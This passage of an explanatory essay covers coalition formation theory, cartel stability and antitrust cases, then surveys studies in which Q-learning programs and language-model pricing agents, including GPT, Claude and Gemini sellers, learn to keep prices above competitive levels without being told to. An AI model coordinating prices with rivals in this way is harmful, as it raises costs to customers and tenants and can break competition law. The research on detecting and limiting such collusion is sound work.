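All these gains are relative to acting alone. The secure-transmission study doesn't compare its coalitions with the best possible partition, which would be extremely hard to find for 45 users. Even twenty agents can be partitioned in about 52 trillion ways. Computer scientists call the search for the partition with the highest total value *coalition structure generation*.

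In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) asked how much of this search could be skipped while still guaranteeing a result not too far below the best. They assumed that no coalition has a negative value and that nothing else is known about the values in advance. A search must then include every coalition at least once, because any one it missed could be worth far more than all the rest. The smallest search that does this checks the grand coalition and every division of the agents into two groups, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions for n agents.

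| Agents | All partitions | Partitions to check for any guarantee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 10 | 115,975 | 512 | 0.44% |
| 20 | about 52 trillion | 524,288 | 0.0000010% |

The guarantee is weak. The best partition has at most n coalitions, and none can be worth more than the most valuable coalition in the game. The search has already examined that coalition, so the best partition it found is worth at least 1/n of the true best. For ten agents, this could mean only a tenth of the possible value. Checking one more partition, the one in which every agent is alone, improves the guarantee to a fifth. After that, the guarantee improves much more slowly.

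Merge-and-split checks only the moves open to the current coalitions, so in general it has no such guarantee. In Apt and Radzik's four-agent game, a run that stopped at 1 instead of 2 would still stop there if the missed pair were worth 1,000. Games with a D_c-stable partition are the exception, because every run reaches that partition. Saad and colleagues point out that whether their network has one depends on where the users and eavesdroppers are.

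An exact search can use *dynamic programming* to avoid examining every partition separately. It works through the coalitions from smallest to largest and finds the best way to divide each one, reusing the stored answers for smaller coalitions. For a coalition of four, it compares the value of keeping all four together with the best result for each division into two groups. The number of steps grows as 3ⁿ for n agents, so each additional agent triples the work.

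*Coalition Structure Generation*, a 2015 survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, reports that the basic method takes hours on a desktop computer for 30 agents. The time triples with each added agent, so 45 agents would take about 14 million times as long, or well over a thousand years. A refined version does about a third of the work and solves a 15-agent problem in a hundredth of a second. Another algorithm's running time grows more slowly in theory, as 2ⁿ for n agents, but it multiplies such enormous numbers that it needs several months for 15 agents.

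Researchers have also developed *anytime* algorithms, which can stop early and return the best partition found so far. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) describes several that also use dynamic programming. Other researchers do not seek the exact optimum. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) still gives 3ⁿ as the running time of exact dynamic programming and proposes faster approximate methods. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a search for a path and is designed for large numbers of agents.

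Even with a faster computer, there would still be some need for local rules. A central planner would need the value of every coalition, and the positions that determine those values would keep changing while it collected the values. It would also need the power to impose its answer. As Sandholm and colleagues note, one agent may be able to do the search alone, but the others may not consent to the result.

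### What held by design

The wireless models satisfy most of the theory's assumptions because engineers designed them to. A device can calculate its data rate in a coalition that doesn't exist yet, provided it knows how strongly signals travel between users, receivers and eavesdroppers. The secure-transmission study assumes that users know this perfectly, even for the eavesdroppers, and describes its results as an upper bound for cases where they don't. There are no externalities because only one coalition transmits in each slot, so how outsiders group themselves doesn't affect its signal. If coalitions transmitted at the same time, their interference would make each one's value depend on the others. Rahwan and colleagues show that when such effects can take any form, nobody can be sure of the best partition without checking every one.

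The devices are also self-interested only in a limited sense. Each compares its own payoff before and after a move, but then follows the prescribed procedure. A truly selfish device might misreport its position, or let its partners relay its data and then switch off during their slots to save its battery. Sandholm and colleagues took this problem more seriously. Their method for self-interested agents to share the work of searching for a partition included an enforcement mechanism, because an agent would otherwise look only for partitions that favoured itself. Even so, they had to assume that agents do not "recollude outside the protocol".

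The simulations therefore do not test whether selfish agents keep their agreements. They do support the prediction that if coordination uses more resources as a coalition grows, agents who follow the merge and split rules will stop merging well before they form the grand coalition.

A simple example shows how such a limit depends on the cost of coordination. Suppose any merger of two groups saves 10, because the joint group needs one server instead of two, and coordination costs 2 for every pair of agents in the same group. Merging groups of sizes m and n creates mn new pairs, so it is worthwhile only if 2mn is less than 10. Two groups of two can merge, since the new pairs cost 8. But a group of five would gain by splitting into a two and a three, which saves 12 in coordination and costs 10 for the extra server. No coalition larger than four can last. If coordination cost 0.1 per pair, one-twentieth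 as much, the limit would be 20, five times as large.

Software agents that share a message channel do not need more power to reach a distant partner, so distance will not keep their coalitions small. The time they need to read one another's messages might, and so might their errors, which can add up as they do in spectrum sensing. Sandholm and colleagues name communication overhead and possible antitrust penalties as two reasons why merging may not benefit agents. When communication has little overhead, the risk of punishment may be the more important limit, especially if a larger group is easier to detect.

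## Price cartels among firms

A few firms can agree on a price in a single meeting, so the effort of coordinating does little to keep a price cartel small. The firms outside the cartel matter more. When a cartel cuts output to raise the price, its rivals also get the higher price and can produce more to take advantage of it. The cartel's profit therefore depends on how many rivals it faces and whether they have formed cartels of their own. A value function v(S) cannot represent this dependence because it assigns each coalition a single number.

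*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) replaced the ordinary value function with a *partition function*, v(S; P), which gives the payoff of coalition S when all the agents together form the partition P. The ordinary value function is the special case in which S earns the same in every partition that contains it. The partition function requires far more information. With ten agents, it has 562,595 payoffs, one for each combination of a coalition and a partition that contains it, compared with 1,023 when each coalition has a single payoff.

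*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) gives climate treaties as another example, since the signatories' payoffs also depend on what other countries do. Economists such as Yi (1997) classify these games by whether a coalition gains or loses when outsiders merge. Externalities are *positive* if it gains, as a firm does when its rivals form a cartel and raise the price, and *negative* if it loses, as a firm might when its rivals pool their research and cut their costs.

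### Three firms in one market

Suppose three firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each seller, whether a single firm or a cartel acting as one, chooses how much to produce and takes the output of the others as given. Economists call this *Cournot competition*. If the others produce Y in total, a seller that produces q earns q(12 − Y − q), which is highest when q = (12 − Y)/2. With m sellers, each one therefore produces 12/(m + 1), the price is also 12/(m + 1), and

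profit per seller = 144/(m + 1)².

| Partition | Price | Profit per seller | Profit per firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| A pair and an outsider | 4 | 16 | 8 in the pair, 16 outside | 32 |
| Full cartel | 6 | 36 | 12 | 36 |

A seller's profit depends on how many sellers are in the market, not on how many firms merged to form that seller. When two of the three firms merge, their combined profit falls from 18 to 16, while the outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16. If all three merge, each earns 12 instead of 9. A firm that then leaves the full cartel earns 16 if the other two stay together, but only 9 if they break up.

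### What the merge and split rules predict

The merge and split rules can still be applied if the other coalitions are assumed to stay as they are during each move. Under the total-payoff standard, three separate firms can merge at once, which raises their combined profit from 27 to 36, but no two of them will merge without the third. A pair facing an outsider can either merge with it, which raises the total profit of all three from 32 to 36, or split, which raises the pair's own profit from 16 to 18. The full cartel has no reason to split, so every run ends there, provided three firms can merge in one step. If only two firms can merge at a time, firms that start separate stay separate.

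Under the Pareto standard, with equal shares and no side payments, the firms also end up in a full cartel, but a pair has to split before all three can merge. The outsider won't join a pair, because its profit would fall from 16 to 12. But each member of the pair can raise its profit from 8 to 9 by splitting, and then all three firms gain by merging. The full cartel lasts because a firm needs its partners' consent to leave, which real firms usually don't. A firm that left would gain 4 but cost each partner 4, so the partners would refuse.

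With more firms, a run may never end. Suppose six firms face the same demand and rank groupings by total payoff.

| Move | Number of sellers | Joint profit of the firms that move |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the six firms merge | 6 → 2 | 14.7 → 16 |
| The five split into one and four | 2 → 3 | 16 → 18 |
| The four split into one and three | 3 → 4 | 9 → 11.5 |
| The three split into one and two | 4 → 5 | 5.8 → 8 |
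| The last two split | 5 → 6 | 4 → 5.9 |

All six firms are now separate, and the same five can merge again. Apt and Witzel's proof that runs always end does not apply here, because every split lowers the profit of the firms outside it. The first split cuts the outsider's profit from 16 to 9, and later splits hurt firms that had just been in the cartel.

### Why a merger can lose money

The loss that two of three firms suffer by merging is an example of the *merger paradox*. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that some mergers in Cournot's model reduce the merging firms' joint profit.

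It looks like a paradox because the merged firms could apparently keep producing 3 units each. But if the outsider still produced 3, the pair would do better to cut its output from 6 to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and the pair's profit to 20.25. The outsider knows this and produces more. The two sellers settle at 4 units each, so the pair gives up a third of its sales, and the price doesn't rise enough to make up for the loss. The pair would like to promise to keep its output at 6, but after the merger the outsider has no reason to believe it.

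One can calculate how large a merger has to be. If k of n firms merge, they leave n − k + 1 sellers in the market, so their joint profit rises if

144/(n − k + 2)² > 144k/(n + 1)².

For two or more merging firms, this simplifies to k + √k > n + 1. The smallest profitable cartel has nine members in a market of ten firms, 17 in a market of 20, and 92 in a market of 100. The share of firms needed to break even is lowest in a market of five, where a merger of four exactly breaks even. This gives the best-known result of Salant and colleagues, that a profitable cartel needs at least four-fifths of the industry.

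The four-fifths figure depends on the model's assumptions that demand is a straight line, costs are equal and constant, merging brings no savings, and outsiders respond to a merger by producing more. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, outsiders usually respond by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firms. A small cartel is therefore more plausible in some markets than the four-fifths rule suggests.

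### What a firm expects when it leaves

Even a profitable cartel has trouble keeping its members, because firms outside it earn more. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) examines whether the advantage of staying outside makes every cartel unstable.

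In their model, k of n identical firms form a cartel and set the price. The other firms take this price as given and produce until an extra unit would cost more than the price. A cartel is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. For any given cartel, outsiders always earn more than members. But a firm that leaves makes the cartel smaller, which lowers the price, and with a finite number of firms this loss can outweigh the advantage of being outside.

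d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists in this model. Start with a cartel of one firm, which is internally stable. If no outsider wants to join, it is stable. If one does, let it join. It will not want to leave again, because that would undo a move it has just gained from. Continue until nobody wants to join or no outsiders remain.

The proof does not guarantee that a stable cartel will have much effect on prices. d'Aspremont and colleagues give an example in which demand is linear and grows in proportion to the number of firms, and unit costs rise with output. Whenever this market has more than three firms, the only stable cartel has three members. With four firms in the market, the cartel raises the price by about 16% over the competitive level. With ten, it raises the price by about 2%, while a cartel of all ten would raise it by a third.

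By the same test, however, no cartel is stable among the three firms in the Cournot example. A member of the full cartel would leave because its profit would rise from 12 to 16, and a member of a pair would leave because its profit would rise from 8 to 9. But this test assumes that the firms left behind stay together, and the result changes if they don't.

*Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) develops several stability concepts for cases like this. Under *γ-stability*, the members left behind break up into single agents, as if their agreement had required everyone's participation, while under *δ-stability* they stay together. A firm considering leaving the full cartel expects a profit of 9 under γ and stays, but expects 16 under δ and leaves. A more pessimistic firm could assume that its former partners would do whatever hurt it most. Ray and Vohra find this hard to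 justify in a market like Cournot's, since the partners would have to flood the market and destroy their own profits.

Whether a firm gains by leaving the cartel depends on what the other two do next. They would earn 8 each as a pair and 9 each apart, so they would break up. A firm that foresees this compares the 12 it earns in the cartel with the 9 it would earn after the breakup, not the 16 it would earn if the other two remained a pair, and it stays. Economists call an arrangement that survives such reasoning *farsightedly stable*.

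Small changes in payoffs can change the answer. Ray and Vohra give an example in which three agents contribute to a public good. As in the cartel, each gets 12 if all of them cooperate, and a lone outsider gets 16. But the remaining pair gets 7 each, and all three get 6 each if nobody cooperates. The pair now prefers to stay together, so the outsider keeps its 16 and full cooperation fails.

The number of firms can also affect whether a full cartel survives. Ray and Vohra's 1997 theory of *equilibrium binding agreements*, described in their survey, assumes that coalitions can break up but cannot merge again. In the Cournot example, five firms earn 7.2 each as a full cartel. If one leaves, the other four earn 4 each as a bloc, but they can raise this to 4.5 by splitting into two pairs. Neither pair then splits, because the other would split too and every firm would earn 4. The firm that left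 faces only two rivals and earns 9, more than its 7.2 in the cartel, so a full cartel of five firms does not survive in this theory, although one of three does.

If firms can merge again after a break-up, a full cartel may survive with any number of firms. Chander proves that sharing profits equally in the full cartel, or grand coalition, is farsightedly stable in a class of games that includes this one. A firm that leaves can expect the remaining coalitions to break up one by one until every firm is alone. It can then expect the firms to form the full cartel again on the same terms, which would put it back where it started.

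But the firm that leaves would still come out ahead if the break-up takes one period and the reunion another. It earns 16 and then 9, for a total of 25, while a loyal member earns 24. Ray and Vohra show that such temporary gains can keep a group forming and dissolving forever when agreements last only one period. The threat of collapse therefore holds a cartel together only if the collapse would last.

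### Firms that commit in turn

In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch (1996) assumes that firms cannot leave a cartel, which avoids guesses about what would follow a departure. One firm proposes a cartel. If every firm it names accepts, the cartel forms and its members can neither leave nor admit anyone else. If a firm refuses, it makes the next proposal. A firm may also propose a cartel containing only itself, which commits it to staying out. Members of a cartel share its profits equally.

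The first firms to move use this power to stay out until just enough firms remain to gain from a cartel. Those firms then form one. With six firms, the first stays out and the other five merge. Each of the five earns 3.2, slightly more than the 2.94 it would earn if all six were separate, and the outsider earns 16. If a second firm also stayed out, it would earn only 2.94, because the remaining four would lose by merging and so would stay separate.

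All six firms would earn 6 each in a full cartel, so five of them do much worse than they could because one moved first. In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999), firms also bargain over how to divide the profit. When the firms are identical and patient, the same cartels form as in Bloch's model. A firm that refuses an offer can make the next one, so no firm can demand much more than an equal share.

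The prediction depends on the first firm convincing the others that it will never join, even if they refuse to form a cartel without it. Few firms could make that commitment. Firms might approximate it with a long-term supply contract or a large investment in capacity, and software agents might do so by letting others read their code.

### Keeping firms to the agreement

All these theories are about which cartels form, and they assume that members then produce the agreed amounts. Courts do not enforce price-fixing contracts, so the members themselves have to make cheating unprofitable.

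In the full cartel, each of the three firms produces 2 units and earns 12. If two of them keep to this output, the third can raise its own to 4. The price then falls from 6 to 4, and the cheating firm earns 16 while the others earn 8 each. If the firms interacted only once, every firm would therefore cheat.

If the firms meet again, they can threaten to go back to competing. Suppose they all produce the cartel quantity until somebody cheats, and then each earns 9 in every later period. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period, so that a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ now. Loyalty pays if

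12 + 12δ + 12δ² + … ≥ 16 + 9δ + 9δ² + …

A firm that cheats gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later period, so the condition becomes 4 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/7. For firms that meet this condition, the agreement is binding even though no court enforces it.

The same calculation for n firms gives a threshold of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1). It rises with n because each member's share of the cartel profit shrinks faster than what it can earn by cheating.

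Firms that set prices instead of quantities face a stronger temptation to break the cartel. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz point out in *Quasi-monopolies* that a firm that slightly undercuts the monopoly price should attract the whole market. In the example, it would earn almost 36 instead of 12. But the punishment is also harsher, because firms that compete on price with identical products drive their profits to zero. Staying in the cartel is at least as profitable as undercutting if 12/(1 − δ) ≥ 36, so δ must be at least 2/3. With n firms, the threshold is 1 − 1/n.

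| Number of firms | Threshold when firms choose quantities | Threshold when firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

These thresholds assume that all firms are equally patient. Under price competition, a firm that values next period's profit at δ times this period's needs at least a 1 − δ share of the cartel's profit. With less, it will undercut the others and take the whole market until they respond. The others can therefore keep an impatient firm in the cartel by giving it a larger share. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones.

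These thresholds are low for ordinary firms. A weight of 4/7 corresponds to an interest rate of 75% per period. At a more normal rate of 10% a year, cheating in the three-firm cartel would pay only if the others failed to notice for almost six years. With ten firms choosing quantities, the others would have to miss it for about three years. A high chance that the market will soon disappear has the same effect as impatience, because the firm then has less expected future profit to lose by cheating.

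A cartel's members must also be able to tell when somebody has cheated. A low price may come from a partner's extra output or from weak demand, so a cartel that punishes every price drop will often punish loyal members. The threat of punishment is also weaker than the calculation suggests, because punishing costs the loyal firms 3 per period as well. After a while, everyone would gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again, and if firms expect that, the threat deters cheating much less.

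Firms patient enough to meet the threshold can sustain a cartel, but they can also go on competing forever, since no firm gains by cutting its output alone. The repeated game does not explain how firms move from competition to collusion, so economists closely study meetings and messages between competitors and, more recently, whether pricing algorithms can collude without them.

Antitrust law makes the same condition harder to meet. If each member of the three-firm cartel expects to pay an average fine of f per period for as long as the cartel lasts, including the period in which somebody cheats, the threshold rises from 4/7 to 4/(7 − f). It is 0.8 when f is 2. When f is 3, the cartel cannot survive because its members earn no more than they would by competing. *Leniency programmes*, which spare the first firm to confess, make cheating more attractive. If a firm that cheats can avoid that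 period's fine by confessing, a fine of 2 raises the threshold to 0.86.

### Cartels in practice

According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which draws on research on human collusion, collusion is easier when a small number of actors meet repeatedly and can observe one another, when newcomers find it hard to enter, and when members can detect and punish cheating. These conditions largely match the theory.

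Many of these cases involve few firms. Two Australian waste companies, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to raise their prices, and a court fined Bingo AU$30 million and Aussie Skips AU$3.5 million. The delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo divided up markets between them and agreed not to hire each other's staff. The European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016, was larger. According to the Commission, the cartel's members made about 90% of medium and heavy trucks in Europe and colluded for 14 years. That share is above the 80% that Cournot's model requires, although one case cannot confirm the rule.

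Through leniency, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion for its part in the truck cartel, which it had revealed. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut its partners without their noticing at once. In a container shipping case, the Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, since rivals could use the announcements to coordinate.

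The truck cartel lasted unusually long. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a survey of the empirical research, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow put the average duration at about five years, though many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. All such figures come from cartels that were discovered or operated legally, so they may be a poor guide to how long undiscovered ones last.

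Levenstein and Suslow also found that cheating was a less important cause of collapse than new competitors and the difficulty of adjusting the agreement when conditions changed. This fits the low thresholds for patient firms and suggests that outsiders often threaten a cartel more than its members do. In France, three mobile operators long avoided offering cheap plans that would have competed with their expensive ones. All three launched low-cost brands because they expected competition from a fourth operator, Free Mobile, which entered the market in 2012.

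## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high by responding to each other's prices, without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

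The programs used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After every period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period, as in the cartel calculations. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 6. If the price brings a profit of 0.3 and leads to a situation where the highest estimate is 6.2, the new estimate is 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, and it does this less often over time. The program has no instructions to cooperate or to punish anyone.

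In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. If they competed, each would charge about 1.47, the price at which neither could gain by changing its own price for one period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each of which ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

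They measured the outcome by how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms obtained:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

With two firms, profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each firm earned about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. By comparison, in early laboratory experiments with people, three sellers rarely colluded tacitly and four almost never did, although some later experiments found more collusion.

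Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments supports them. To test for this, they waited until two pricing programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the discounted profit of the program that did it by 3 to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

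The programs never learned the permanent punishment that textbook models of cartels often assume. Because they experiment at random, one of them would eventually have triggered it by accident, and both programs' prices would have stayed low.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Prices can also stay high because a program has learned badly. It may try a low price a few times early on, when its rival's price is also low, and earn little. It then rarely tries that price again, even after the rival has raised its own price and undercutting would be profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue that this lack of exploration can produce outcomes that only look like collusion. An older study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) supports them. It found that Q-learning programs kept output below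 the competitive level, and cut it even further when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, which left them unable to punish a rival.

Calvano and colleagues answer this objection well for their own programs. Without memory, the programs earned little more than the competitive profit. When the weight they put on the next period's profit fell to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit by responding imperfectly. However, the profit gain rose slightly when the weight fell further, which doesn't fit the other results. The researchers suspect that this change also disturbed the learning process.

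However, the reply covers only Q-learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices can become competitive if a program also learns from the profits that other prices would have brought. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning methods in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller got every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB had competitive prices. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest permitted price, although UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for answering a rival's price cut. So the critics are right that high prices do not establish collusion, and not all learning programs tend to collude.

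Q-learning is also slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance would shorten the delay before collusion but not eliminate it.

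Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software merely predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained as well. This suggests that the programs weakened competition. However, the researchers could not observe the programs, so they could not tell whether the programs punished price cuts.

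### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the same two-seller market. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own notes from the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

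The researchers compared two prompts. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. When a seller with the first prompt competed against one with the second, the seller with the first prompt charged more and earned less.

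To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged about 0.04 more, in a market where the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding a price war therefore affect prices, but they can explain only part of why prices stayed high. The models mentioned price wars in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

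Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 43% of the possible gain from collusion in the same market, with a median of 60%.

How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high, even for identical products, when they set a new price every period after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead saw a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each price. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

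### More sellers, and sellers that differ

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers in experiments with a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The table compares their results with those for Q-learning.

| Sellers | Q-learning: share of the possible gain | Language models: price above competitive level | Periods until language models settled |
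|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 64% | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 56% | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | – | 3% | not within 1,000 |

Groups of three language models charged higher prices than pairs, perhaps because the monopoly price rises with the number of products. Beyond three, collusion became weaker and slower, as the theory of cartels predicts. Five sellers failed to collude, seemingly because they had trouble finding a common price in the first place. The theory's usual explanation, that a member of a larger cartel has more to gain by cheating, doesn't account for this failure. The prompt told each seller to value the next period's profit at 0.95 times the current period's, which, with identical products, would be enough to sustain a cartel of 20 price-setting firms.

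Prices can also stay high with five firms. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and prices averaged 12 to 32% above the competitive level in three runs. The four largest firms, with 95% of the market, produced less than they would have under competition, while the smallest produced more. This looks like a cartel of four with one outsider, although nobody had chosen its members.

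Differences between sellers usually made collusion harder. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one told to consider only the current period, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. The impatient seller charged 1.60 and the patient one 1.65, so the impatient one got more customers. Similarly, an impatient cartel member needs a larger share to stay loyal. Hiding the rival's past prices from one seller reduced the margin to 7%. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a high price. But a larger and a smaller version of the same model colluded almost as well as two large ones, though they took more than twice as long.

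In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) assigned the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek to four sellers in various combinations, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods.

| Four sellers | Share of the possible gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 0 |
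| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because its sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level in most runs, which drove customers away. The sellers were not competing hard. Mixing different models did not reduce collusion on average. Pairs of Gemini sellers, which always opened at a price of 3, seemed to lead other models to charge more, but with only 20 runs per combination, the effects of particular pairings are uncertain. The market with one model from each company offers the clearest evidence that a mix of models can help customers.

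The sellers that kept the price up gained less than the sellers that undercut them. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers competed, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and obtained 59% of the possible gain, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and obtained 87%. Lee compares this with the price-leadership model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, in which firms outside a cartel earn more than its members.

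### A group that nobody proposed

Under the merge rule, agents choose whether to join a coalition, but the sellers in these experiments never face that choice. The closest they can come to an offer is charging a high price and waiting, and they lose sales if nobody follows. In one of the runs by Keppo and colleagues, a language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. Its Q-learning rival kept changing its price regardless, and the language model eventually lowered its own to 1.51.

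Membership is just as hard to define. A value function assigns the same value to any two pairs of identical firms, but the re-matched Q-learning programs earned far less with a new partner than with the old one. They had learned to coordinate with a particular rival. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found the same weakness in trained programs moved to new environments. Coalition theory may describe the prices that a pair eventually reaches, but it can't predict how two programs will behave when they are first matched.

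The theory better predicts how sellers divide their gains. When one of two firms had lower costs, maximising joint profit would have required it to sell more and the other to sell less. A cartel that could make side payments would compensate the less efficient firm, but the programs had no way to pay each other. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs settled on prices that gave up some joint profit and favoured the less efficient firm. At the largest cost difference tested, the profit gain was 71%, compared with 85% when costs were equal. This division is roughly what one would expect under the Pareto standard.

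The reason sellers stay in the group also varies. Q-learning programs punish price cuts, so staying is in their interest. The language models in Lee's experiment mostly did not punish them. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. If three sellers charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Against rivals this slow to react, a seller that looked for such opportunities would probably take them. These high prices may therefore last only because no seller checks whether a lower price would earn more. In four runs, all the Gemini sellers stayed at a price of 3, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

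### Many landlords, one vendor

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a US company that sells rent-setting software, in August 2024. It alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, which the software then used to recommend rents to all of them. If the allegation is true, landlords who had each signed up only with RealPage could coordinate without ever meeting, and the group included everyone who bought the software.

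Ordinary cartels struggle to attract members because outsiders earn more. Landlords who use the same rent-setting software avoid this problem because the software also saves work and forecasts demand, so each has a reason to buy it whatever its competitors do. Once enough landlords have bought it, the vendor can coordinate their prices, even if none of them bought it for that purpose. The agreement is loose because landlords can reject a recommended rent, although the government alleged that RealPage made accepting one easier than rejecting it.

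Defenders of such software argue that it helps competition. In the summary of their case by Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, rents can respond faster to the market and fall sooner in a downturn, and better forecasts may tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. However, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that coordination through pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month.

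RealPage agreed to a settlement with the Department of Justice in November 2025, subject to court approval. Under the settlement, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. The company must also change features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users, and accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In separate private lawsuits, landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million. Keppo and colleagues' experiment, which hid one seller's data from another, gives some support to limits on data sharing, but landlords can still see their competitors' advertised rents.

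Sharing a vendor is not illegal in itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, where the plaintiffs did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow its recommendations. The first state laws on shared pricing algorithms followed within months:

- **New York** banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among them, with effect from December 2025. RealPage sued, arguing that the ban violates free speech.
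- **California** passed a law for all industries, in force since January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its prices.
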